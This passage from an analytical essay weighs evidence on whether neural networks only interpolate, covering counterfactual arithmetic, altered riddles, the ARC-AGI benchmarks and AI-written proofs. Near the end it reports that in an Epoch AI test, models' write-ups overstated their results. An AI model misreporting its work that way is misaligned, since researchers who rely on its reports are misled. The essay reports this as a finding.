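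This agrees with the SCAN result that accuracy on "jump" rose as the training set included more "jump" commands. It also agrees with the experiments of Behnia and colleagues, whose networks recalled facts in new kinds of sequence if the training data was varied enough. Behnia and colleagues also found that networks learned more slowly from varied data, so a moderate amount of variety gave the best results when training time was short.

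### Small networks and large ones

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch on artificial data, so the researchers could be sure which combinations were new. Large language models may behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to larger models. The exponent that Chang and colleagues measured was the same for networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which uses a continuous measure of how well the training tasks cover each component, extends its analysis from small models to Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B, openly available models with about one billion and eight billion weights. However, Li and Webb found that their networks applied the rule differently from the large language models examined in earlier research, even though both had learned to represent abstract roles.

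The objection is stronger against the failures than against the successes, because a small network's failure is weak evidence about a larger one with better data. But a single small network that recombines parts correctly refutes the claim that networks cannot do so. If variety in the training data leads networks to general rules, models trained on a large share of human writing should recombine parts better than the small networks did. The improvement on three-digit multiplication since 2023 is consistent with this, but it could also come from more training on arithmetic.

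### Counting every recombination as interpolation

A defender of the slogan can accept all the successes and say that recombining familiar parts is a form of interpolation. On this view, "jump twice" is within the training distribution because the network has seen both "jump" and "twice". The argument has some merit, since Lake and Baroni themselves observed in 2017 that their training and test commands look quite similar when described by rules instead of words.

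But this reply undermines the best evidence for the slogan. If "jump twice" is inside the training distribution, then the recurrent networks that got 1.2% of such commands right were failing inside it, and so were the networks that scored below 20% on the film questions. A defender who counts those failures as evidence for the slogan can't also count the later successes as interpolation.

Anyone who gives this reply also accepts that networks can do most of what critics have said they can't. Thirteen words were enough for 20,910 commands, and an ordinary vocabulary can make a practically unlimited number of sentences. If networks can interpolate to all of them, "merely" hardly restricts anything. It would exclude only inputs with a part that never occurred in training. Nobody could work out some of these, such as the missing entries in Chang's random tables, but others are possible, such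 as Marcus's odd numbers, which a convolutional network has already copied.

The claim is easier to defend if its defenders choose the level of description before the test. They could use Lake and Baroni's 2023 conclusion that a network handles new tasks only if they resemble tasks it has practised. This fits both the success with "jump" and the complete failure on longer action sequences. It also predicts that the failure should disappear if the practice tasks regularly require longer answers than their examples show, and persist if they don't.

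## Familiar tasks with changed rules

Language models train on a huge number of additions, almost all of them in base 10. A tester can create a counterfactual variant by asking for the same addition in base 9, which takes about the same amount of work.

To add 47 and 35 in base 10, one starts with the right-hand column, 7 + 5 = 12, writes 2 and carries 1. The next column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens. The right-hand column still adds up to twelve, but twelve is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The next column again gives 8, so the answer is 83. Both calculations take two column sums and one carry.

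A model that answers 82 has done the familiar task, adding in base 10, instead of adding in base 9. If such errors are common, they are strong evidence for the slogan, because difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the wrong answers match the base 10 ones. Scattered wrong answers, such as 73 from a dropped carry, are weak evidence, since anyone can slip when using an unpractised method. Equal accuracy in the two bases is evidence against the slogan, unless the model's training data also contained plenty of base 9. The tester has to choose sums whose answers differ between the bases, which rules out 12 + 34 because it is 46 in both.

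### The models of 2023

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks on this principle and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, which newer models have long since replaced. To check whether each model had understood the changed rule, they also asked it a much easier question that depended on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one (after 18 comes 20). The table gives some of the results for GPT-4, which in most cases was told to think step by step.

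| Task | What changed | Accuracy with usual rules | Accuracy with changed rules | Accuracy on the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Positions in a list count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
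| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute is inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 usually passed the check, so misunderstanding the new rule can't explain most of these drops. That explanation is harder to rule out for the weaker models. Without step-by-step prompting, Claude's accuracy at addition fell from 99.8% in base 10 to 0.2% in base 9, but Claude also got fewer than half of the check questions right.

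The models still did better than guessing on most of the tasks when the rules were changed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. Chess is the clearest case of this reliance, since guessing would score 50%.

These scores don't show which wrong answers the models gave. A score of 38.6% in base 9 could come from a model that often answered in base 10 or from one that made scattered mistakes. The drawing task is more informative. GPT-4 had to write code that drew an object upside down or on its side, and add a straight line at the top of the picture as a check. It got the line right but drew a house and a penguin the usual way up, which is the memorised answer. Its attempts at a cake and a unicorn were hard to recognise, which could mean that drawing them in an unusual orientation is harder.

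Wu and colleagues also compared several changes to the same task. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but GPT-4 did better in bases 8 (60.2%) and 16 (74.0%), which are more common, than in bases 9 (38.6%) and 11 (56.5%). Its accuracy at placing guitar chords, however, generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one, except for one popular alternative. A forecast would therefore have to specify whether variants are ranked by how common they are or by how close they are to the standard version.

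Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. Much of the failure was therefore easy to repair without further training, although a gap remained in base 9.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A model can also fail when the rule stays the same but the correct answer is an unusual piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that because language models train by predicting the next word, they should do better when the right answer is a likely sequence of words. One test used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words, but only 13% of unlikely ones.

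The result suggests that GPT-4 combined the rule with its expectations about text. A person who deciphers half a sentence and guesses the rest would also do better with likely messages, while someone who applies the rule to each letter wouldn't need to guess. McCoy and colleagues present this partly as a criticism, but they also find it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode the cipher at all.

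The same group then tested o1, which OpenAI had explicitly trained to reason, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did substantially better than earlier ones on many of the tests, but its performance still depended on how likely the text was, although less strongly.

### School arithmetic with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic, and wrote 50 new versions of each. They changed the names and numbers but kept the method of solution the same. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on the new versions, while one that had memorised the published problems should do worse.

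They also added clauses that look relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini, a small reasoning model, and the much weaker Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
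|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct (v0.1) | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The results for new numbers don't support such a general claim well, because GPT-4o and o1-mini lost no accuracy.

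Even the drops in the smaller models are less certain than they look. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 open models. Using a statistical model that allows for differences in problem difficulty, they found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range did not increase significantly. When they allowed for the size of the numbers, the effect disappeared in four of the eight models.

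Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out why models did worse on the new versions. One small model, Phi-2, no longer did worse when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that its problem was calculation. Only Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B had drops for which they found no explanation other than memorised patterns. A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems, but these drops can't support a conclusion about language models in general.

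The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, and the errors were more informative. Subtracting the small kiwis looks like a memorised habit of using every number in the problem, although the answer itself was not memorised, since the numbers were new. Another problem includes today's prices and the irrelevant fact that they were 10% lower last year. When asked what a customer should pay now, o1-preview subtracted the 10%.

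That habit usually works in school problems, and pupils may have it too. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any people, so the results don't show whether the models were easier to mislead than people are. Some clauses are more confusing than the one about kiwis. One problem asks how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might reasonably wonder whether the donated items count.

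### When the old method no longer works

For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions, and had mathematically trained PhD students write two new versions of each. Both versions stay close to the original wording but have a different answer from the original. The original method still solves the first version but not the second.

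| Model | Original problems | Changed, same method works | Changed, same method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

The reasoning models in this table no longer show a gap when a change leaves the method intact. GPT-4o and o1-mini had also kept their accuracy on the school problems with new numbers. This is evidence against the slogan, because a model could not have solved these new problems by repeating a stored answer. A critic can still say that the models had memorised the method, but people also solve routine problems with methods they have learned.

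The larger drop in the last column is weak evidence for the slogan, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made those problems harder. The errors are more useful. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 groups of three, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the changed version, the three present in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first was sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be consecutive, but the person in the middle seat must also present second. That happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

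Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 attempts, it got the problem right half the time, and 30% of its wrong answers came from this mistake. After inspecting 20 errors by hand across the changed problems, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation caused about 40% of the errors by o1-mini and 25% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted an error as memorisation if the model kept an assumption that no longer held or applied the old technique without checking whether it still worked. The sample is small, but it suggests that both explanations are partly right, since some errors followed the original problem and others were the ordinary mistakes one would expect on harder mathematics.

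### Are the changed versions harder for people too?

Unfamiliar rules may make a task harder for anyone. Wu and colleagues accept that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. They expect that people could adapt given enough time, but didn't test this.

In a letter-string analogy, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average student on most types of these puzzles. Critics suspected that similar puzzles had been in its training data, so they shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt. In one such alphabet, g follows v and z follows f. If q a h v becomes q a h g, then k w b f should become k w b z, although in the usual alphabet the letter after f is g. The GPT models did much worse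 on these versions.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because solvers have to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. They gave the puzzles to almost 200 people and to two versions of GPT-4, one of which could write and run code. People also found the puzzles harder when the letters moved two places instead of one. GPT-4 without code did worse than people, but with code it did about as well. It used the code only to look up positions and had to find the rule itself.

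GPT-4 and people also made similar errors. When GPT-4 used code, 46% of its errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier experiment by the critics. For example, one can read the same change to a string as putting the letters in order or as swapping the second letter with the fourth, and the two rules give different answers for a new string.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule in an unfamiliar alphabet, but one group of its errors also fits the slogan. GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. It didn't use code to check the distance and assumed the usual step of one. Webb and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty with counting, but a model that fell back on the familiar version of the puzzle would have given the same answers.

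*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) then reported a larger comparison, in which 263 people took the letter-string tests. On simple puzzles, people remained accurate with shuffled alphabets and with alphabets made of symbols, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. On more complex puzzles, people and models both did poorly, even with the normal alphabet, so those results provide little evidence about the slogan.

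The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. This weakens the counting explanation for puzzles that require only the next letter, though finding one letter is easier than solving the whole puzzle.

Lewis and Mitchell found a similar difference with digit matrices, which don't use an alphabet. These are grids of numbers with one entry missing, normally at the bottom right. Moving the gap didn't affect people's accuracy, but the models' accuracy again fell sharply. Greater difficulty for people therefore can't explain the models' drop. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed either group's accuracy. The comparison is limited because Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts and didn't test reasoning models or models that could run code.

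### Puzzles that become easier

A tester can avoid much of the argument over difficulty by making the changed version easier than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) does this with 97 "unpuzzles", which are well-known logic puzzles altered so that common sense gives the answer immediately. For example, a river-crossing puzzle could be changed so that the boat has room for everyone. All the models tested, including the reasoning models o3 and R1, did much better on the original puzzles than on the unpuzzles. Some of the wrong solutions were almost identical to the solution to the original puzzle.

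The researchers also had language models rewrite each unpuzzle with a new setting and wording but the same logic. Models could fail on an unpuzzle even when they solved the rewritten versions. The resemblance to a famous puzzle was therefore causing errors, which is close to ideal evidence for the slogan. The result also shows that the models had the ability to solve the unpuzzles but didn't use it.

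*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports similar errors in eleven leading models tested on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones, often confidently repeating a solution that no longer worked.

Not every strange error by a reasoning model is of this kind. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that o3, asked to add 34,825 and 6,071 in a misleading context, answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. o3 would not have memorised 9,496 as the answer to a similar problem, and this is only one example, so it is very weak evidence that the model depends on familiar problems.

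*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) compares nine newer models with 100 people. The researchers collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, simply because it is the next day.

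| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

The altered riddles were much easier than the originals for people and much harder for the models, so the objection about difficulty fails here. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't. These answers did not always repeat the original solution, because a model can also make up a new trick.

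Fascendini and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, a reversal that difficulty alone doesn't predict.

The comparison with people is slightly uneven. Each person answered three original and three altered riddles in random order, with no time limit, and so had a chance to notice that some had no trick. The models were given each riddle separately and produced a one-sentence explanation. All nine models also ran without extended step-by-step reasoning, so the results only show how they answer quickly. They may do better with more time, although the results for o3 and R1 on unpuzzles suggest that reasoning did not remove the problem in 2025.

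Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception among the nine models. It reproduced 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, the same share as Claude Opus 4.6, but it solved 86% of the altered riddles, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35%. Evidently, a model can memorise a riddle without always giving the memorised answer to an altered version. A forecast based only on familiarity with the riddles would have been badly wrong about one of these two models.

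## What happens to the claim when a predicted failure disappears

A critic can treat one exception, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a curiosity, but that is harder when most leading models stop making the errors the critic predicted. Chollet's textbook is a good case because its 2025 edition makes definite claims about what language models can't do, and developers have since released much stronger models.

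### The textbook's predictions

In the closing chapters of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a language model as a database of small text-processing programs memorised in training. Given something with "no direct equivalent in its training data", he writes, "it's helpless". He adds that success depends only on how familiar a problem is, not on how complex it is. Nobody can check this as it stands, because he doesn't say what counts as a direct equivalent, but he is more specific about arithmetic, wording and riddles.

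Chollet's arithmetic example is 4357 + 8936. He says that leading models add numbers correctly only about 70% of the time unless they pass the sum to a Python program. That figure was already too low for short numbers in 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and it is even harder to reconcile with the three-digit multiplications that most models can now do without writing any steps. But his explanation, that a network learns an approximation to addition and never the exact procedure, may still hold, because models still get some of those multiplications wrong.

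He also wrote that changing the names in a problem can significantly degrade a model's performance. This was true of some small models on school arithmetic, but in 2024, before the book came out, GPT-4o and o1-mini kept their accuracy when the names changed. He calls language models "entirely incapable" of combining the functions they have memorised, citing Dziri and colleagues, but in their tests GPT-4 got more than half of the three-digit multiplications right.

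The prediction about riddles has held up best. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the well-known trick question has one kilo of each. Chollet says companies patch such prompts one at a time and small changes bring the errors back. In June 2026, most of the models that Fascendini and colleagues tested still did far worse on altered riddles than on the originals, at least when they answered without extended reasoning.

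### The ARC puzzles

In 2019, Chollet had designed a test of his broader claim, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The puzzles used for official scores are secret.

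Chollet's puzzles meet several of the conditions for a fair test. He finalized them before the models existed, kept the test items out of the training data as far as he could, and checked that people find the puzzles easy.

For five years the results matched Chollet's prediction. In a statement reposted by Willison (2024), he said that scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. According to the textbook, GPT-4.5 reached about 10% in 2025, although models had grown roughly 50,000-fold since GPT-2.

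The same statement reported the result that ended this pattern. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a $10,000 computing budget, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said all intuitions about AI would need updating.

In March 2025, François Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but takes people about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. GPT-4.5 scored 0% on it, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, and o3 scored 3%, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. A third set, ARC-AGI-3, followed in March 2026. The September 2026 figures for the first two sets come from ARC Prize's official table of scores.

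| Puzzles | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (GPT-6, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% (o3, 2025) | 95.0% (GPT-6, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

### Crediting test-time adaptation

Chollet attributes o3's success to test-time adaptation, though o3 is itself a deep network that OpenAI trained by gradient descent. Online critics have accused him of blaming deep learning when a network fails and crediting something else when one succeeds.

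In Chollet's partial defence, he had distinguished between fixed and adaptive systems before o3. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that whether language models would soon master ARC was an empirical question, but he doubted that language models alone, or larger ones, would do it. Two weeks before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize wrote that progress had stalled by June because every notable system relied on language models built exclusively on deep learning. All the leading entries in the foundation's 2024 competition used test-time adaptation, and the best reached 53.5%.

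The revised claim also makes new predictions, including that language models without test-time adaptation will keep doing badly on ARC-AGI-1, however large they grow. A larger model that did well would have refuted this, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) reported that the latest such models still performed poorly.

Another prediction is that adding adaptation to a model should raise its score even if its training data stays the same. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54% when it ran with software from the company Poetiq that makes a model repeatedly check and refine its answers. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Both predictions could have failed, so the appeal to test-time adaptation is a real revision of the claim, not an ad hoc rescue.

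Chollet doesn't say clearly where adaptation begins. In his textbook, he counts a search through written reasoning steps as test-time adaptation, but earlier in the same chapter he treats the instruction to "think step by step" as a better way of querying the database. In both cases the model writes intermediate steps and then uses them, so a critic could classify a given system either way after seeing its score.

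CompressARC, a small network that Chollet and colleagues also describe, is a difficult case for any version of the slogan. It has only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, about twice GPT-4.5's share. Chollet's distinction covers this, because all the learning happens during the test. But the network's only training examples are the few pairs in the puzzle, and it learns from them by ordinary gradient descent. So gradient descent as such wasn't what prevented GPT-4.5 from solving the same puzzles.

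Chollet's positive forecast has also done well. He recommended program synthesis, in which a system writes candidate programs and tests them, with a deep network guiding the search, and he expected interest in it to grow over 10 to 20 years. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system of roughly this kind. Its agents, based on an openly available language model, write programs that transform the grids, then test and revise them. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition reached 91.25% on the secret puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

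According to the textbook, ARC-AGI-2 would require "something beyond current [test-time adaptation] techniques". Frieder attributes the high score to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any single one. We can't judge whether that goes beyond the techniques of 2025, because Chollet didn't specify what the "something" would have to do.

### Knowledge coverage

By January 2026 Chollet and colleagues were making a narrower claim. They wrote that reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if the training text covers the relevant knowledge and there is a way to check whether an answer is right. They expected the systems to struggle on other tasks, whereas they considered human reasoning much less dependent on knowledge of the subject.

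The ARC Prize Foundation suspected that even its secret puzzles resembled ones that models had trained on. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions. The foundation's evidence came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colours by digits, and the foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or say which digit meant which colour. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC.

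This is good evidence that ARC data was in the training set, but not that the data explains the score. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much it helped. One could find out more by assigning the digits to colours at random for each puzzle. A model that relies on having seen many ARC puzzles should then do worse, while one that works out each rule should do about as well.

If critics infer from a model's success that its training data covered the task, the new claim is as circular as the old one. ARC-AGI-3 avoided this by trying to ensure in advance that its tasks were new. It consists of small games on a 64 by 64 grid, and the player is told neither the rules nor the goal. The designers avoided resemblance to existing video games and made the secret games different from the published ones. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at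 most half as long as two separate programs combined.

The scoring rewards economy. If people typically finish a level in h moves and the model needs a moves, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the easy first one at human speed earns one fifteenth of the total, or 6.7%.

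At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. At least two of ten human testers completed each game without any preparation. These results were close to what we would expect if the claim about knowledge coverage were true.

The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, seemed to confirm it even better. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Mathematics has a huge literature and proofs that can be checked, while ARC-AGI-3's new games have neither. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* presented the score as a sign that AI still struggles with "fluid" intelligence, the kind needed for unfamiliar problems.

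Part of the failure came from the official harness, the software that connects a model to the game, which had been discarding the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model did much better when it could keep that reasoning and condense long histories. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

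Then, in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning but supplies no strategy for the games. By December, according to Faisal, a later version of the model had reached 70.3% and 100%.

ARC Prize conceded that one of its predictions had failed. Before the launch, it had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. At its maximum reasoning setting, with the more favourable harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is demanding because it is the median for people who completed the level and excludes those who gave up. People are still much cheaper, at roughly $13 per game for a human tester before bonuses, compared with about $340 for the 99.9% run.

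Astra also makes it harder to say which systems adapt. It scored 96.7% with the more favourable harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". This doesn't refute the claim about fixed models, because Astra could still learn from earlier moves in the same game. But testing that claim on a current system evidently takes more than switching off its reasoning.

### What a defender can say about the games

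A defender's best reply is that OpenAI may have trained its model on similar games. Chollet had allowed for this in February 2026, when he wrote that he expected AI to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year and that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it directly. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* had already described laboratories tuning their systems to the logic of the earlier puzzles.

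Because this explanation came before the result, it is not ad hoc. It also predicts that the same model will do much worse on some other kind of unfamiliar game that is just as easy for people. An early experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows what such a result would look like. Researchers who had seen three of the public games built a harness to help it play. The harness raised its score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but the help didn't transfer to another, where the score stayed at 0.0%.

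Nobody has reported a comparable pattern for Astra. ARC Prize's analysis mentions no sign of special training and calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization". A defender of the claim who insists that the training data must have covered these games, with no evidence except that Astra won, is again drawing the boundary after seeing the result.

A commenter at The Algorithmic Bridge dismissed a perfect ARC score in advance. Citing Popper, the commenter argued that the purpose of ARC is to refute the idea that a model has human-level intelligence, so if GPT reached 100%, "it will still be irrelevant". The reasoning is sound for that purpose, because a model could pass ARC and still lack human-level intelligence. But it doesn't protect the claim that networks merely interpolate. That claim predicts failure on unfamiliar tasks, so a pass on such a task has to count against it.

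Chollet accepts this more readily than the commenter does. In a remark that Willison reposted in 2025, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic possible test of adapting to the unfamiliar, and took failure as a sign of "near-total inability" to adapt. He also treats a pass as evidence of some fluid intelligence.

### Proofs that nobody had written

A critic can always suspect that a close copy of a puzzle or game was in the training data, but that suspicion is much weaker for a famous open problem. One such problem, proving VP ≠ VNP, had been open since the late 1970s. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen".

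The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with ten rows, each combines more than 3.6 million products. Students learn a shortcut for the determinant in their first algebra course, and its number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of rows. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Lance Fortnow, who works on such questions, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in his November post "VP ≠ VNP".

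A defender who calls this interpolation would have to say that the proof lies somewhere between proofs in the training data. In one sense it does, since every step in Lean applies a known rule. But by that standard, every proof by a human mathematician is interpolation too, so the claim would no longer draw the contrast with people that "merely" was meant to express.

The result fits the claim about knowledge coverage much better. Ten months earlier, Chollet and colleagues had listed mathematics among the subjects where reasoning systems were succeeding, and had said that AI was beginning to produce new scientific knowledge in well-covered fields. VP ≠ VNP belongs to a field with decades of literature, and a computer can check the proof. So the result contradicts the simple form of the slogan but agrees with what Chollet, its best-known defender, was already saying.

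He had also set a limit that is harder to apply. The January report described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper in April described them as well outside our reach. Neither defines the phrase, so readers can say that the new proofs crossed the limit or that they solved an old problem within an old paradigm, depending on whether they admire the proofs.

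According to Faisal, ARC Prize held in December that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. The foundation's examples included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. This could be a fair test if the foundation decides what counts as a new idea before it sees which tasks the models fail.

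The proofs refute the claim that such systems cannot produce important results absent from their training data. They can't be used to estimate how often to expect such a result, because companies announce the problems their models solve, not all the ones they attempted. Nobody has measured how far the methods in these proofs are from earlier ones, either.

### A training method the models had not seen

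A test by the research group Epoch AI supports the opposite conclusion. "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026) describes asking models to invent an AI training method that performed as well as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

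The result is a problem for anyone who thinks the proofs settled the matter. AI research is well documented and experiments give feedback, so the two conditions for reliable automation seem to hold, yet both models failed. A defender of knowledge coverage could answer that a training experiment is a slower and noisier check than Lean.

The slogan predicts the failure directly, but the test has no control task of equal difficulty. People did invent the method, but most research teams might not have managed it with the same budget. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the method. They did better, as the slogan would predict, although they may also have been more capable in general. Even they didn't fully solve the task, and if models struggle with a method they have read about, novelty can't be the whole reason the others failed to invent it.

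### Models with a cut-off year

Epoch AI could treat the method as new because it appeared after the training data cutoffs of the first two models. A longer interval would allow many more such tests. Someone could train a model only on text from before a chosen year, then ask it for discoveries that people made later. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built such models, called Ranke-4B, with training text that ends in 1913 or at one of several later dates.

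The design has two advantages over testing on open problems. The answers are already known, so testers can choose the questions beforehand and count failures as well as successes. They can also give the same question to several models trained with different cut-off years. This changes the question's distance from the training data while keeping its difficulty the same, as in the experiments that removed sketches and paintings from CLIP's training images.

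A collection of old text can contain newer knowledge, through misdated scans or a modern editor's introduction, so testers would have to search for this. There is also much less old text than modern text, so a model trained on what survives from before 1913 will be weaker than a current one. If it fails to discover something, the cause may be that weakness instead of a limit on networks in general, so a success would be more informative than a failure.

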